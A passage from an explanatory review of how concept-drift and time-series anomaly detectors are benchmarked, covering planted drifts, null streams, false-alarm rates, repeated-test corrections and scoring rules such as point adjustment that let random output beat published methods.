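Souza and colleagues had the drift dates but still compared seven detectors mainly by accuracy and number of alarms. On the balanced INSECTS-Abrupt stream, accuracy rose with the number of alarms from DDM (5 alarms, 60.4%) through Page–Hinkley (6), ADWIN (7), CUSUM (8) and SEED (21) to STEPD (28 alarms, 66.0%). EWMA was the exception, with 90 alarms and 65.4% accuracy. Souza and colleagues also plotted STEPD's alarms against the true dates and found that it had detected all five drifts. Its other 23 or so alarms were repeated or false, even though it gave the highest accuracy.

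### Changing recorded data from a chosen date

Altering existing records is cheaper than raising mosquitoes, and it works on any labelled dataset. *Learning Parameter Distributions to Detect Concept Drift in Data Streams* (2020) shuffled five well-known datasets to remove unknown drift and then introduced sudden drifts. Cerqueira and colleagues developed this into a general procedure with random choices and many repetitions:

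1. Shuffle the recorded stream, so that any drift it already contains disappears.
2. Choose a random point between 50% and 80% of the way through as the start of the drift, d_s.
3. Alter the examples from that point on. For an abrupt drift, alter all of them. For a gradual drift of width w, alter the example at time t with probability (t − d_s)/w until this reaches 1, and then alter every example.
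4. Run the classifier and the detector on the stream, and record the alarms.
5. Repeat with a new shuffle, a new starting point and new random choices, 50 times for each dataset and drift type.

For example, if a gradual drift starts at record 30,000 and spans 2,500 records, record 31,000 has a 40% chance of being altered. The alarms then go through the windowed scoring described earlier.

The classifier, a Hoeffding tree, keeps learning throughout and does not reset when the detector signals drift. A false alarm therefore can't improve a detector's score by resetting the classifier, which was the main problem with using downstream accuracy as a metric.

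The procedure alters the data in one of four ways:

| Drift type | Change after the drift starts | Inputs change? | Relation of labels to inputs changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class prior | Examples of one class drop out with a fixed probability | Usually | Yes |
| Label swap | Examples of one class get another class's label | No | Yes |
| Feature permutation | The inputs trade places in a fixed random order | Yes | Yes |
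| Feature filtering | Examples drop out if one input exceeds its earlier median | Yes | No |

Class-prior drift counts as real drift because removing examples of a class makes that class less likely at every input. Removing 80% of its examples cuts its odds to a fifth of what they were, so a probability of 50% at a given input falls to 17%.

### Which detectors did best

Cerqueira and colleagues tested 14 detectors on seven datasets, including Electricity, Forest Covertype and Rialto. These are some of the average F1 scores for abrupt drifts:

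| Detector | Class prior | Label swap | Feature permutation | Feature filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| STEPD | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| ABCD | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| ADWIN | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| DDM | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| GMA | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Page–Hinkley | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| ABCD(X) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

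All of these except ABCD(X) monitor the classifier's errors. STEPD compares the classifier's recent accuracy with its overall accuracy, and GMA uses a moving average of the errors. ABCD(X) is a version of ABCD that monitors the inputs.

SEED and STEPD were the most consistent detectors, and Cerqueira and colleagues recommend them when the type of drift is unknown. Even so, each detected only 58% of the abrupt label swaps, and only 23% of their alarms were correct when the swaps were gradual.

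Cerqueira and colleagues explain the zeros for ABCD(X) by noting that a detector without labels can't pick up changes that affect only the labels. This explains the label swaps, but it is less convincing for class-prior drift, which usually changes the inputs too. It can't explain the 0.02 for feature filtering, which changes only the inputs. ABCD(X) seems to detect feature permutation very well and the other changes poorly.

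They also ran the error-following detectors on streams from three generators, and SEED came first or second in all six comparisons. On these streams, nearly every detector did better on gradual drifts than on abrupt ones, the reverse of the result on altered real data. For example, ADWIN's F1 on SEA was 0.04 for abrupt drifts and 0.54 for gradual ones. The finding that gradual drifts are harder to detect may therefore depend on the data.

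### What a timer would score

The benchmark doesn't include a trivial baseline, but the score of one is easy to work out. If alarms don't depend on the data, the share that falls in the acceptance window is the window's share of the stream. On Electricity, the window for an abrupt drift covers 2,500 of 45,312 examples, or 5.5%, which is also the average over the seven datasets. A timer that fires every 100 examples never misses a drift, so its recall is 1. Its F1, averaged over the datasets, would be about 0.10.

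Six of the 14 detectors scored 0.10 or less on abrupt label swaps. For gradual drifts, the window also includes the transition and is twice as long, so a timer's precision would average 0.11. Only SEED, STEPD and ABCD had higher precision than that on gradual label swaps. (Some averages may be low because they include runs without any alarms, but this can't apply to detectors such as GMA that found every drift.)

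GMA had the best average rank for gradual feature filtering, detecting all the drifts with a precision of 0.07. A frequent timer would also detect all of them, with a precision of roughly 0.08 to 0.13, depending on whether the dropped examples count towards the length of the window. Cerqueira and colleagues warn that GMA fires too often to be practical, but including a timer in the table would have shown that GMA's top rank was not evidence that it could detect drift.

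### Tuning on the other datasets

A detector's settings can matter as much as its design, and a tester who chooses them on the test data will overstate the detector's quality. Cerqueira and colleagues therefore propose leave-one-dataset-out tuning. To test a detector on the Electricity dataset, they try 30 random settings on the other six datasets, choose the one with the best average F1, and use it on Electricity. They repeat this for each of the other datasets.

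Tuning raised the median F1 of most detectors, especially for abrupt drifts. It did not help SEED, but Cerqueira and colleagues attribute much of STEPD's success to it. Their results are therefore hard to compare with those of Iovine and colleagues, who left every detector at its default settings.

The search was also much more thorough for some detectors than for others. The permitted values allow 6 settings for ADWIN, 36 for STEPD, 700 for SEED and 1,764 for Page–Hinkley. Thirty random tries cover most of STEPD's settings but about 4% of SEED's and under 2% of Page–Hinkley's. Cerqueira and colleagues conclude that Page–Hinkley has "fundamental limitations" because it still did poorly after tuning. That seems too strong after such a small search, particularly since Page–Hinkley did well in their own test with OzaBoost. Iovine and colleagues also found its combined scores competitive, because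 it raised few false alarms.

Leaving out one dataset tests whether settings carry over to new data, but not whether they carry over to new kinds of drift, because the tuning datasets contain the same four alterations. A stricter test would also leave out a drift type.

### What shuffling removes

Shuffling guarantees that the only drift in the stream is the planted one. It also removes temporal dependence, as Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge. On the electricity data, shuffling cuts the accuracy of always predicting the previous label from 85% to 51%.

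Shuffling the stream probably makes false alarms rarer than they would be in use, because DDM and similar detectors assume independent errors. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.3 that decays geometrically with distance, the standard deviation of the error rate over a long window is √(1.3/0.7), or about 1.36, times what the detector assumes. A threshold of three assumed standard deviations is then only 2.2 real ones, and the chance of crossing it in a single check without drift rises from about 0.14% to 1.4%. The real effect depends on how strongly the classifier's errors are correlated, which a tester can measure on the unshuffled stream.

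A less obvious drawback of shuffling is that it blends all the stream's concepts into one. Rialto contains images of buildings over 20 days of changing weather and light. After shuffling, any stretch of the stream contains all of these conditions at once, a mix no deployed camera would record. Souza and colleagues measured how such blending can affect a classifier, using data on two mosquito species at six temperatures. Separate random forests for each temperature averaged 90% accuracy, while a single forest for all temperatures reached 84%. At 24°C the gap was 20 points. A classifier trained on a shuffled stream may likewise make more errors before the planted drift, which would make the drift harder to notice.

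Testers could keep more of the original order by shuffling in blocks. *The Blind Spot Paradox* suggests getting repeated tests from one real stream with a temporal block bootstrap, which builds new streams by resampling stretches of consecutive examples. With the electricity data, a block could be a whole day of 48 records. This would preserve the daily cycle and most of the dependence between neighbouring labels while breaking up slow seasonal changes. It would also create a small artificial jump at each midnight, so testers would need to check how often detectors fire on the resampled stream before adding a known drift.

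### Planting realistic drifts

The planted changes may not resemble natural ones either. Feature permutation on the Nebraska weather data could put air pressure in the temperature column, which a data-processing fault might cause but a change in the weather would not. Label swaps have a different problem on data with two classes, such as Electricity. Giving all examples of one class the other's label leaves every example with the same label, so the "new concept" is trivial to learn. Cerqueira and colleagues used this combination to check whether their ranking depended on the classifier.

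*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) changes the labels in a more plausible way. It takes product data from the online retailer Trendyol and replaces the labels with artificial ones, based first on how similar products look and later on how similar their descriptions are. A retailer might care about either kind of similarity. The two rules disagree on about 57% of examples. The inputs stay the same, so any drift is purely real drift.

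In *Real vs. Virtual Drift* (2026), Hinder, Brinkrolf and colleagues propose a way to take both the inputs and the labelling rules from the real stream. They first use a drift detector to divide the stream into batches with little internal drift, then shuffle each batch to remove what remains. They use statistical tests to confirm that the batches differ. Next, they train a model, such as a random forest, to estimate the probability of each label from the inputs and the batch number. Finally, they use the model to relabel the inputs of one batch as if they had come from another.

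A summer batch and a winter batch of electricity data give four combinations of inputs and labels. Starting from summer inputs with summer labels, switching only the labels to winter produces pure real drift, and switching only the inputs produces pure virtual drift. In general, n batches give n² combinations, which the tester can join abruptly or gradually at any time.

Hinder and colleagues used the method to check the common belief that real drift does more harm than virtual drift. They trained five types of classifier on 400 examples and tested each on 200 examples without drift, 200 with real drift and 200 with virtual drift, repeating this 500 times per stream. On generated data, both kinds of drift usually lowered performance, and real drift did so more often, which agrees with the earlier literature. On data based on real streams, the effects were much weaker, and virtual drift was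 slightly more harmful for every classifier except the support vector machine. Hinder and colleagues call this "nearly opposite" to the pattern on generated data.

Adding 200 examples from a different concept to the 400 training examples usually made the classifier worse on generated data with real drift. On the real streams without artificial label changes, the extra examples improved the classifier more often than not, so discarding old data after a drift may be a mistake.

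These results come from a small sample. Only three of the five real datasets (Electricity, Forest Covertype and Nebraska Weather) had enough natural real drift to use without artificial label changes. The labels also come from a model, so the test misses any real drift that the model fails to learn and could make real drift look milder than it is. And the experiment used separate training and test sets, not a stream. If the finding holds more widely, though, the weak scores on feature filtering in Cerqueira and colleagues' benchmark deserve more attention, because feature filtering is the benchmark's only purely virtual drift.

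### What a tester should publish

A score on planted drifts depends on how the tester planted them, so other researchers need the following details to interpret or repeat it:

- The type of drift, including which classes or inputs it affects and how the tester chose them.
- Its size, for instance as the share of labels that change. Swapping one of Rialto's ten equally common classes changes 10% of labels, while a swap on Electricity changes 42% or 58%, so the same "label swap" is a much bigger drift there.
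- Its speed, meaning the width of the transition, and whether the acceptance window starts or ends with it.
- The position and number of drifts. Suppose a detector finds every drift and also raises a false alarm every 10,000 examples. On a stream as long as Electricity with one drift, its precision is about 0.18. With ten drifts it would be about 0.69, although the detector is no better.
- The number of repetitions. With 50 runs, a detection rate of 58% has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so small differences on one dataset mean little.
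- The data, the metric and the number of settings used for tuning.

The code and random seeds should be public too. It also helps to write down the hypotheses before running the tests, as Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues did in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026). They used eight real streams and five altered ones with known drift dates to test a policy that can retrain a model, alert a person or return to an earlier version. One altered stream contains corrupted inputs instead of a true drift, so retraining on them would be a mistake.

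Sadeghian and colleagues knew the dates of the drifts, so they could count how often the policy retrained before any drift had begun. It did so between an eighth and a third as often as a system that retrained whenever its detector fired. But on most of the altered streams it had a lower net utility, which they define as correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks. They report that their main hypothesis, that the policy would never do meaningfully worse than the simpler ones, was wrong.

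## Counting false alarms on data that has not changed

Planted drifts show whether a detector finds changes. A good detector also rarely raises false alarms, and testers can measure this without knowing when drift occurred. They run the detector on a null stream, in which nothing changes, and count the alarms, all of which are false. It is hard to find a stream that hasn't changed but still resembles the data the detector will monitor.

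### Where to get a null stream

A tester can simulate a null stream by running a generator without changing its rule. Such a stream certainly has no drift, but detectors may raise fewer false alarms on it than they would in use, as with shuffled data, because its successive examples may be uncorrelated. *CaDrift* (2026), which introduces a generator with built-in temporal dependence, tested popular generators for this correlation. It found none, except in some of RandomRBF's inputs, but found plenty in real datasets.

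Shuffling one period of real data, as in Cerqueira and colleagues' benchmark, keeps the values realistic but removes the temporal dependence. Even weak dependence can cause excess false alarms. In *Change-point detection for multivariate and non-Euclidean data with local dependency*, Chen (2019) examined a test that decides whether a sequence has changed by comparing it with shuffled copies of itself. On 10,000 unchanged sequences in which each observation carried over only a tenth of the previous one, the test reported changes too often.

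Chen's remedy is to choose a random starting point, move everything before it to the end, cut the sequence into blocks and shuffle the blocks. The blocks have to be long enough to preserve the dependence between nearby observations. With blocks of five observations, the false-alarm rate matched the intended rate. On independent data, the test still found 78% of real changes, compared with 79% under ordinary shuffling.

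Resampling test windows from the detector's own reference data causes a different error. If the test window contains examples that are also in the reference set, the two look more alike than the reference set and new data would. A threshold based on such comparisons is too low, so the detector will fire more often than planned. Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021) call this window-sharing bias in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, and avoid it by removing the test window's examples from the reference set before comparing the two.

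A third option is to use data recorded during a period that experts consider normal. This keeps all the dependence in the data, but normal data can still change. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (2022) gives the example of a camera whose reference images cover day and night, while a recent batch covers only the night. The distributions differ, but the operator doesn't want an alarm every evening. The tester should decide before counting whether such alarms are false.

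A stationary process, whose probabilities never change, can still produce a recording with a sudden jump if the timing of the jump is random. *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data* (2023) reports experiments in which a detector located such jumps to within two examples, whether or not the process was stationary. When the process is stationary, the alarm is false to someone who knows the process but correct to someone who sees only the recording.

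One normal period may also differ slightly from the next. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) compared monitors for a classifier that screens a language model's conversations for unsafe content. One monitor, an adapted version of ATC, counts the classifier's low-confidence decisions. These made up 6.1% of decisions in the data used to set the monitor's threshold and 7.3% in later traffic without drift. That difference was enough for the monitor to raise a false alarm on all 90 streams without drift.

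Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) report a similar result in *KAISEN*, using simulated patient data. False alarms depended far more on which patients the simulation drew than on which disease the model predicted, so a threshold tuned on one unchanged cohort didn't suit another. Testers therefore need several null streams, preferably from different periods or sources.

### The arithmetic of repeated tests

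A false-alarm rate that sounds low for one test can be very high for a monitoring system. Suppose a system checks 20 input features every day, each with its own test at the 5% level. If the tests are independent and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one alarm per check is

1 − (1 − 0.05)²⁰ ≈ 64%,

or about 19 alarm days in a month of 30. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests. Here each feature gets a threshold of 0.05/20 = 0.25%, and the chance of an alarm per check falls to about 5%.

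That still covers only one day. *Detection of data drift and outliers affecting machine learning model performance* (2020) applies the same formula to repeated checks: over w independent windows, the chance of no false alarm is (1 − α)ʷ. To keep the chance at 5% for the whole month, the tester has to divide by all 600 tests:

| Threshold per feature | Chance of an alarm per day | Alarm days in 30 | Chance of any alarm in 30 days |
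|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 19 | almost 100% |
| 0.25% | 4.9% | 1.5 | 78% |
| 0.0083% | 0.17% | 0.05 | 4.9% |

Stricter thresholds make real drifts harder to detect. If the test statistic is normally distributed, a shift in one feature that a two-sided test detects 80% of the time at the 5% level is detected only 41% of the time at the 0.25% level. Getting back to 80% takes batches about 1.9 times as large.

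The 64% figure assumes the features are independent. If all 20 were copies of one feature, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 5%. The Bonferroni threshold works whether or not the features are independent, because the chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the individual chances. However, each test must have its intended false-alarm rate.

Many detectors repeat a test at every new example, using a window that hardly differs from the one before. If one window passes the test, the next almost certainly will too. In *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, Cobb and Van Looveren (2023) measured how this affects the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. They set the false-positive probability to 1 in 1,000 per step, which would mean a false alarm about every 1,000 steps if the steps were independent. The average wait was 11 times as long with a window of 100 examples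 and 72 times as long with a window of 500.

A detector that raises fewer false alarms than its nominal rate is also much less sensitive than its operator intended. Temporal dependence in the data can instead push the rate above nominal. Counting alarms on a stream without drift shows whether the actual rate is too low or too high. For instance, *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) set thresholds for a target rate of 1% and measured between 0.96% and 1.14% on fresh normal data from four datasets. On two datasets with many more features, the rate was above target.

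### Five detectors on 30 unchanged days

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated a month of daily monitoring with the Adult Income dataset, which has 14 features and about 30,000 records. Each day's batch was a random sample of the same data as the reference set, so there was no drift. In separate runs, Singh gradually shifted the age feature by 5 to 20 years over ten days.

The study compared the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test with four other detectors. The population stability index (PSI), common in credit scoring, sorts a feature's values into bins and adds up (p − q) ln(p/q) over the bins, where p and q are a bin's shares of the new and reference data. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and least-squares density difference (LSDD) measure the distance between two distributions using all the features together. Adversarial validation uses a classifier, as D3 does.

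These are the averages over five random seeds. The last two columns show the share of drift days with an alarm, for batches of 200:

| Detector | False-alarm days, batch of 50 | Batch of 100 | Batch of 150 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 500 | Detected, 5-year shift | Detected, 20-year shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 40% | 84% |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0% | 46% |
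| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 8% | 74% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0% | 0% |

PSI raised alarms almost every day with batches of 50 or 100. Singh used the standard industry threshold of 0.2, which does not change with batch size. With ten bins, a large reference set and no drift, chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly 9/n for a batch of n records. This average is 0.045 for a batch of 200 and 0.18 for a batch of 50. The second figure is close to the threshold, and there were 14 chances per day to cross it.

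Singh also concludes that a Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms at a cost in sensitivity. The detailed results don't support this. The false-alarm counts for KS, MMD and LSDD are identical with and without the correction at every batch size, and there are no detection rates for the corrected versions. (Singh also gives the corrected threshold as 0.007, but 0.05/14 is about 0.0036.)

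The uncorrected counts are suspiciously low, too. MMD runs one test a day, so at the 5% level it should raise 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, but it averaged about 0.2 across the batch sizes. Fourteen independent KS tests a day at 5% would produce about 15 alarm days. Many of Adult's features take only a few values, which makes the KS test raise fewer false alarms than the nominal 5%, but this seems unlikely to explain a drop from 15 to 0.2. Perhaps the "standard" runs already used a corrected threshold. The PSI results don't have this problem, because PSI had no corrected version.

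### Thresholds with no observed false alarms

Comparing detectors at their default settings mixes up how well each detector separates drift from noise with how cautious its default threshold is. In Singh's table, PSI detected the five-year shift on more days than KS did, but it also raised eight times as many false alarms. With a stricter threshold, PSI might not have detected the shift on more days than KS.

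*What Changed?* therefore ran its comparison twice, first with default settings and then with each detector's threshold calibrated until it raised no false alarms on simulated streams with no change. The calibration streams used different random seeds from the test streams to avoid tuning on the test data.

DDM and EDDM had no suitable setting, since they raised alarms on unchanged data at every setting tried. At its default settings, DDM raised false alarms in 80% of stationary runs. Page–Hinkley stopped raising false alarms only at a threshold where it missed every SEA drift, although at its default settings it missed 5% of drifts overall. ADWIN still missed 60% of the SEA drifts.

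WATCH is a 2025 method that accumulates evidence of how unusual new examples look. The benchmark's own version of WATCH reached zero false alarms during calibration, but it raised alarms on two of five new streams without drift at every threshold tried. It also missed three of five SEA drifts, though it detected STAGGER drifts within 34 to 51 examples.

The paper's own method raised no false alarms and missed no drifts, with detection delays of 500 to 1,650 examples. It uses two classifiers, one of which sees the labels, to tell whether the inputs changed or their relation to the labels did. An independent test on real streams without drift would be more convincing, because the method's inventor also designed the benchmark and simulated streams tend to lack temporal dependence.

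Seeing no false alarms in a small number of runs is also weak evidence that the false alarm rate is low. The paper reports none in 40 runs and calculates that the true rate could still be about 9% per run. By the same calculation, the true rate could be as high as 52% after five calibration streams without a false alarm, and it takes about 370 such runs to bring this upper limit below 1%. A threshold that produced no alarms on a handful of streams can easily fail on the next few, as WATCH's did.

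### Comparing detectors at an equal false-alarm rate

It is better to match detectors at a rate high enough to measure. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the rate from what the operator can tolerate, such as one false alarm per 10,000 examples, before running any detector.
2. Divide the null streams into a calibration set and a test set, by random seed for simulated data and by period for recorded data.
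3. Run each detector on the calibration set at a range of thresholds, and keep the threshold whose rate comes closest to the target. If a detector can't get close, report that as a result.
4. Count the alarms on the test set to see what rate each detector actually has.
5. With the thresholds fixed, run the detectors on streams with planted drifts and compare missed drifts and delays.

The streams of unchanged data need to be long. If false alarms occur independently, a rate estimated from k of them has a relative standard error of about 1/√k, so reducing the error to 10% takes 100 false alarms. At a rate of one false alarm per 10,000 examples, that requires a million examples per detector. If there isn't enough real data, the tester can accept a higher target rate or a larger error.

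The false alarm rate also depends on the length of each stream. Cobb and colleagues explain that a detector with a sliding window of W examples usually can't fire before the window is full, is unusually likely to fire during the next W examples, and is less likely to fire after that. Many short streams can therefore give a different rate from one long stream. Their method avoids this by simulating unchanged streams from the reference data and using a separate threshold for each of the first W tests.

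Step 4 matters because detectors set to the same false alarm rate often have different actual rates. Sandoval and Topcu allowed every monitor a 30% chance of a false alarm per stream. On the 90 null streams, their own monitor raised alarms on 14 and a monitor based on the KS test raised none. Their monitor detected simulated attacks slightly earlier, when attacks made up 11.5% of traffic, compared with 13.4% for the KS monitor. Both monitors stayed within the 30% limit, but theirs raised more false alarms, so its earlier detection may reflect a looser threshold rather than a better monitor.

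Cobb and colleagues dealt with the same mismatch by changing the thresholds. Two existing detectors ran for 15% to 25% longer or shorter than intended before a false alarm, while detectors calibrated with the new method were within about 1%. To compare them fairly, the researchers reset their own detectors to match the waits that the existing ones had actually achieved. They then scored each detector by

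(average run without change − average delay after change) / average run without change.

A detector that runs for 1,000 examples of unchanged data before a false alarm and takes 50 to detect a real change scores 0.95. A random trigger scores 0 because it waits equally long whether or not the data has changed. When the detectors were set to run equally long before a false alarm, the new method and one of the existing detectors had almost identical scores on all four test problems. The new method's advantage was that its false-alarm rate was known, rather than that it found changes faster.

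### Why a silent detector may be useless

A detector that never fires gets a perfect score on every null stream. A trigger that ignores the data and fires at random with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per example exactly meets the target in step 1. Testing on null streams can therefore rule out a detector that fires too often, but it can't show that a detector responds to drift.

In Singh's study, KS and MMD raised false alarms at about the same rate on unchanged data. When the age feature shifted by 20 years, KS raised alarms on 90% of the drift days and MMD on none. MMD might do better with other settings, and Singh recommends choosing its similarity measure carefully, but an operator could not have learned from the false-alarm counts that it needed adjusting.

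## Anomaly detectors and scores that chance can win

Random output has outscored published methods under the most popular scoring rule for anomaly detection, even though many of the field's benchmarks label every point as normal or abnormal. These labels make anomaly detection look easier to test than drift detection.

An anomaly detector looks for single examples, or short stretches of data, that don't fit the normal pattern. *TAB* (2025), a benchmark for time series, describes the task as finding data that come from a different process than the intended one. A drift detector looks for a change in the normal pattern. If a sensor freezes for an hour and then recovers, an anomaly detector should flag that hour. If a plant replaces the sensor with one that reads two degrees higher, a drift detector should raise an alarm, and the higher readings then become normal. Most anomaly detectors give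 each point an anomaly score and flag those that score above a threshold.

### Point adjustment

Anomalies in time series often last for many points, and one flag may be enough to alert an operator. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), a survey of metrics, explains that a person can then inspect the data and find the rest of the anomaly. Under point adjustment, the tester therefore counts every point in an anomalous segment as detected if the detector flags any of them. The tester then computes precision, recall and F1 from individual points as usual.

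Suppose a series has 10,000 points, including five anomalous segments of 100 points each, and a detector flags 2% of points at random. On average it raises 200 flags, 10 on anomalous points and 190 on normal ones. Without adjustment, precision is 10/200 = 0.05, recall is 10/500 = 0.02 and F1 is about 0.03.

With adjustment, the detector gets full credit for a segment unless it misses all 100 points. The chance of at least one flag is

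1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87,

so the expected number of true positives rises from 10 to about 434. The 190 false positives stay the same. Precision is now 434/624 ≈ 0.70, recall is 0.87 and F1 is about 0.77.

The labels in this example are complete and correct, so the fault lies in the scoring rule. One lucky flag earns 100 true positives, while one unlucky flag costs a single false positive. Other rules based on the same idea, that one flag per anomaly is enough, avoid most of this imbalance. These are the scores of the same random flags, computed from expected counts:

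| Scoring rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Point adjustment | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Adjustment only if a flag comes in the first 10 points | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Precision from points, recall from segments | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| Each detected segment counts as one true positive | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.04 |

*Navigating the Metric Maze* recommends the fourth rule, the composite F-score, when one warning during an anomaly is enough. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024), a benchmark designed around industrial practice, keeps the idea of adjustment but adds the third and fifth rules to limit delay and stop long segments from dominating the score.

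### Random scores against seven published methods

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, showed how much point adjustment had distorted the field's results. They analysed a detector that draws each anomaly score at random between 0 and 1 and flags scores above a threshold δ. If a segment has L points and anomalies make up a share γ of the data, then

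recall = 1 − δᴸ and precision = γ × recall / (γ × recall + (1 − γ)(1 − δ)).

(The published formula for recall divides δᴸ by γ, which must be an error, because it would give a recall of −1.65 in the example above. The error doesn't affect the conclusion.) When segments are long, δ can be high enough to avoid most false alarms and leave a good chance of at least one flag per segment. Random flags could reach an F1 of about 0.92 if the 500 anomalous points in the example formed a single segment, but only about 0.37 if they formed 50 segments of 10 points.

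Kim and colleagues then compared random scores with seven deep-learning methods on five datasets. SWaT and WADI come from water-system testbeds, MSL and SMAP from NASA spacecraft, and SMD from servers. They also tried the size of the raw input as an anomaly score, with no model at all. Every method got the threshold that gave it the best F1:

| Dataset | Random, adjusted | Best of seven, adjusted | Random, unadjusted | Raw input, unadjusted | Best of seven, unadjusted |
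|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 0.969 | 0.935 | 0.216 | 0.781 | 0.810 |
| WADI | 0.965 | 0.855 | 0.109 | 0.353 | 0.570 |
| MSL | 0.931 | 0.927 | 0.190 | 0.239 | 0.217 |
| SMAP | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.227 | 0.229 | 0.333 |
| SMD | 0.804 | 0.944 | 0.080 | 0.494 | 0.529 |

With adjustment, random scores beat all seven methods on every dataset except SMD, where anomalies are rarer and the segments average only 90 points. Without adjustment, random scores do badly, but most of the trained methods still fail to beat the raw input. In Kim and colleagues' table, one method, GDN, trails an untrained baseline on MSL, at 0.217 against 0.239, although they say it beat the untrained baselines on all five datasets.

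Unadjusted F1 also has a chance level. A detector that flags every point has a recall of 1 and a precision of γ, the fraction of points that are anomalous, so its F1 is 2γ/(1 + γ). On MSL, where 10.5% of points are anomalous, this gives 0.190, the same score as the random detector. The seven methods scored between 0.190 and 0.217 there, so they did little or no better than flagging every point, regardless of their adjusted scores.

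Kim and colleagues propose a compromise, PA%K, which adjusts a segment only if the detector flags more than K% of its points. In the worked example with K = 20, a random detector would have to flag about a quarter of all points to get many segments adjusted, and the resulting false alarms would limit its F1 to about 0.27. They don't recommend returning to unadjusted F1 alone, because some points inside labelled anomalies look normal and missing them shouldn't lower a good detector's score much.

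### One line of code

A fair scoring rule doesn't help if the benchmark is too easy. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, call a problem trivial if one line of basic MATLAB code solves it. Their typical line flags a point when the jump from the previous value exceeds a constant, sometimes adjusted for how much the series has varied recently. Such rules solved 316 of the 367 series (86%) in a popular Yahoo benchmark. For 193 of those, a fixed limit on the size of the jump was enough.

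Wu and Keogh used the labels to find the best constants separately for each series, so the 86% result doesn't predict how well such a rule would do on new data. It does show that most of the anomalies are sudden jumps, which a detector can find without a complex model. Unlike a random detector, the one-line rule uses the data, so its score is high because the test is easy, not because of luck.

Wu and Keogh also found that in some series, more than half of the test data is one long anomaly. In others, the anomalies tend to come near the end, so a rule that always flags the last point has a good chance of being right. Labels are also unreliable. A record of New York taxi demand has five labelled anomalies, including Thanksgiving and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events that seemed just as unusual, including Independence Day, and a detector that found only those would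 score zero.

Wu and Keogh therefore built the UCR Anomaly Archive, in which each series contains exactly one anomaly that the detector must locate. The median anomaly covers 0.34% of its series, so a random guess is right only about once in 300 tries, or somewhat more often if the tester accepts near misses.

In the thread *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* on a forum run by Numenta, which published the taxi data, one commenter agreed with some of the criticism but found the arguments about labels and late anomalies unconvincing. Wu and Keogh concede that the labelers may have known things that the data don't show. They also say that a one-line solution doesn't make more complex methods useless. Their own archive limits each series to one anomaly, and *PaAno* (2026), which introduces a new detector, lists that restriction among the unrealistic assumptions in existing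 benchmarks.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

*PaAno* drops point adjustment and reports four measures that don't depend on a threshold. It uses TSB-AD, a collection of 1,070 series from 40 datasets that Liu and Paparrizos assembled in *The Elephant in the Room* to replace the flawed benchmarks. Other papers study the metrics themselves. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) classifies them partly by whether they resist random or sparse flags, and *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) sets out properties to check a metric for.

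Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested whether chance can also win under the newer metrics. The test used detectors that know nothing about the anomalies, such as random noise and random walks, on the 250 series of the UCR archive. Lyu counted a series as lost to chance if a random detector reached at least 90% of the best score among six real detectors. The table shows the share of series lost when a tester reports a single random run, the best of 10 or the best of 41:

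| Metric | Single run | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| PA%K, K = 20 | 1% | 4% | 7% |

Affiliation F1 rewards flags that fall near an anomaly, and a typical random run scores 0.68. The two VUS metrics average the area under a curve over different tolerances for where an anomaly begins and ends. VUS-ROC uses the ROC curve, which plots detected anomalies against false alarms. Without the tolerance, the area under this curve averages 0.5 for random scores, but a single run can land far from 0.5 when the series has only one anomaly. VUS-PR uses the precision-recall curve, and the precision of random scores stays close to the share of anomalous points, which is tiny here.

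Lyu recommends metrics based on precision and recall, and asks researchers to report how many runs they tried. The advice seems sound, but the figures for repeated runs overstate the practical danger because they keep the luckiest run for each series separately. A researcher who picks one random seed for the whole archive would gain much less, since luck mostly averages out over 250 series. The single-run figures understate the danger because they compare one random run with the best of six real detectors, and chance would match an average detector more often. The results also vary by dataset. On Numenta's benchmark, the best of 41 random runs came close to the real detectors on 25% of series even under VUS-PR.

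### Rating a detector without labels

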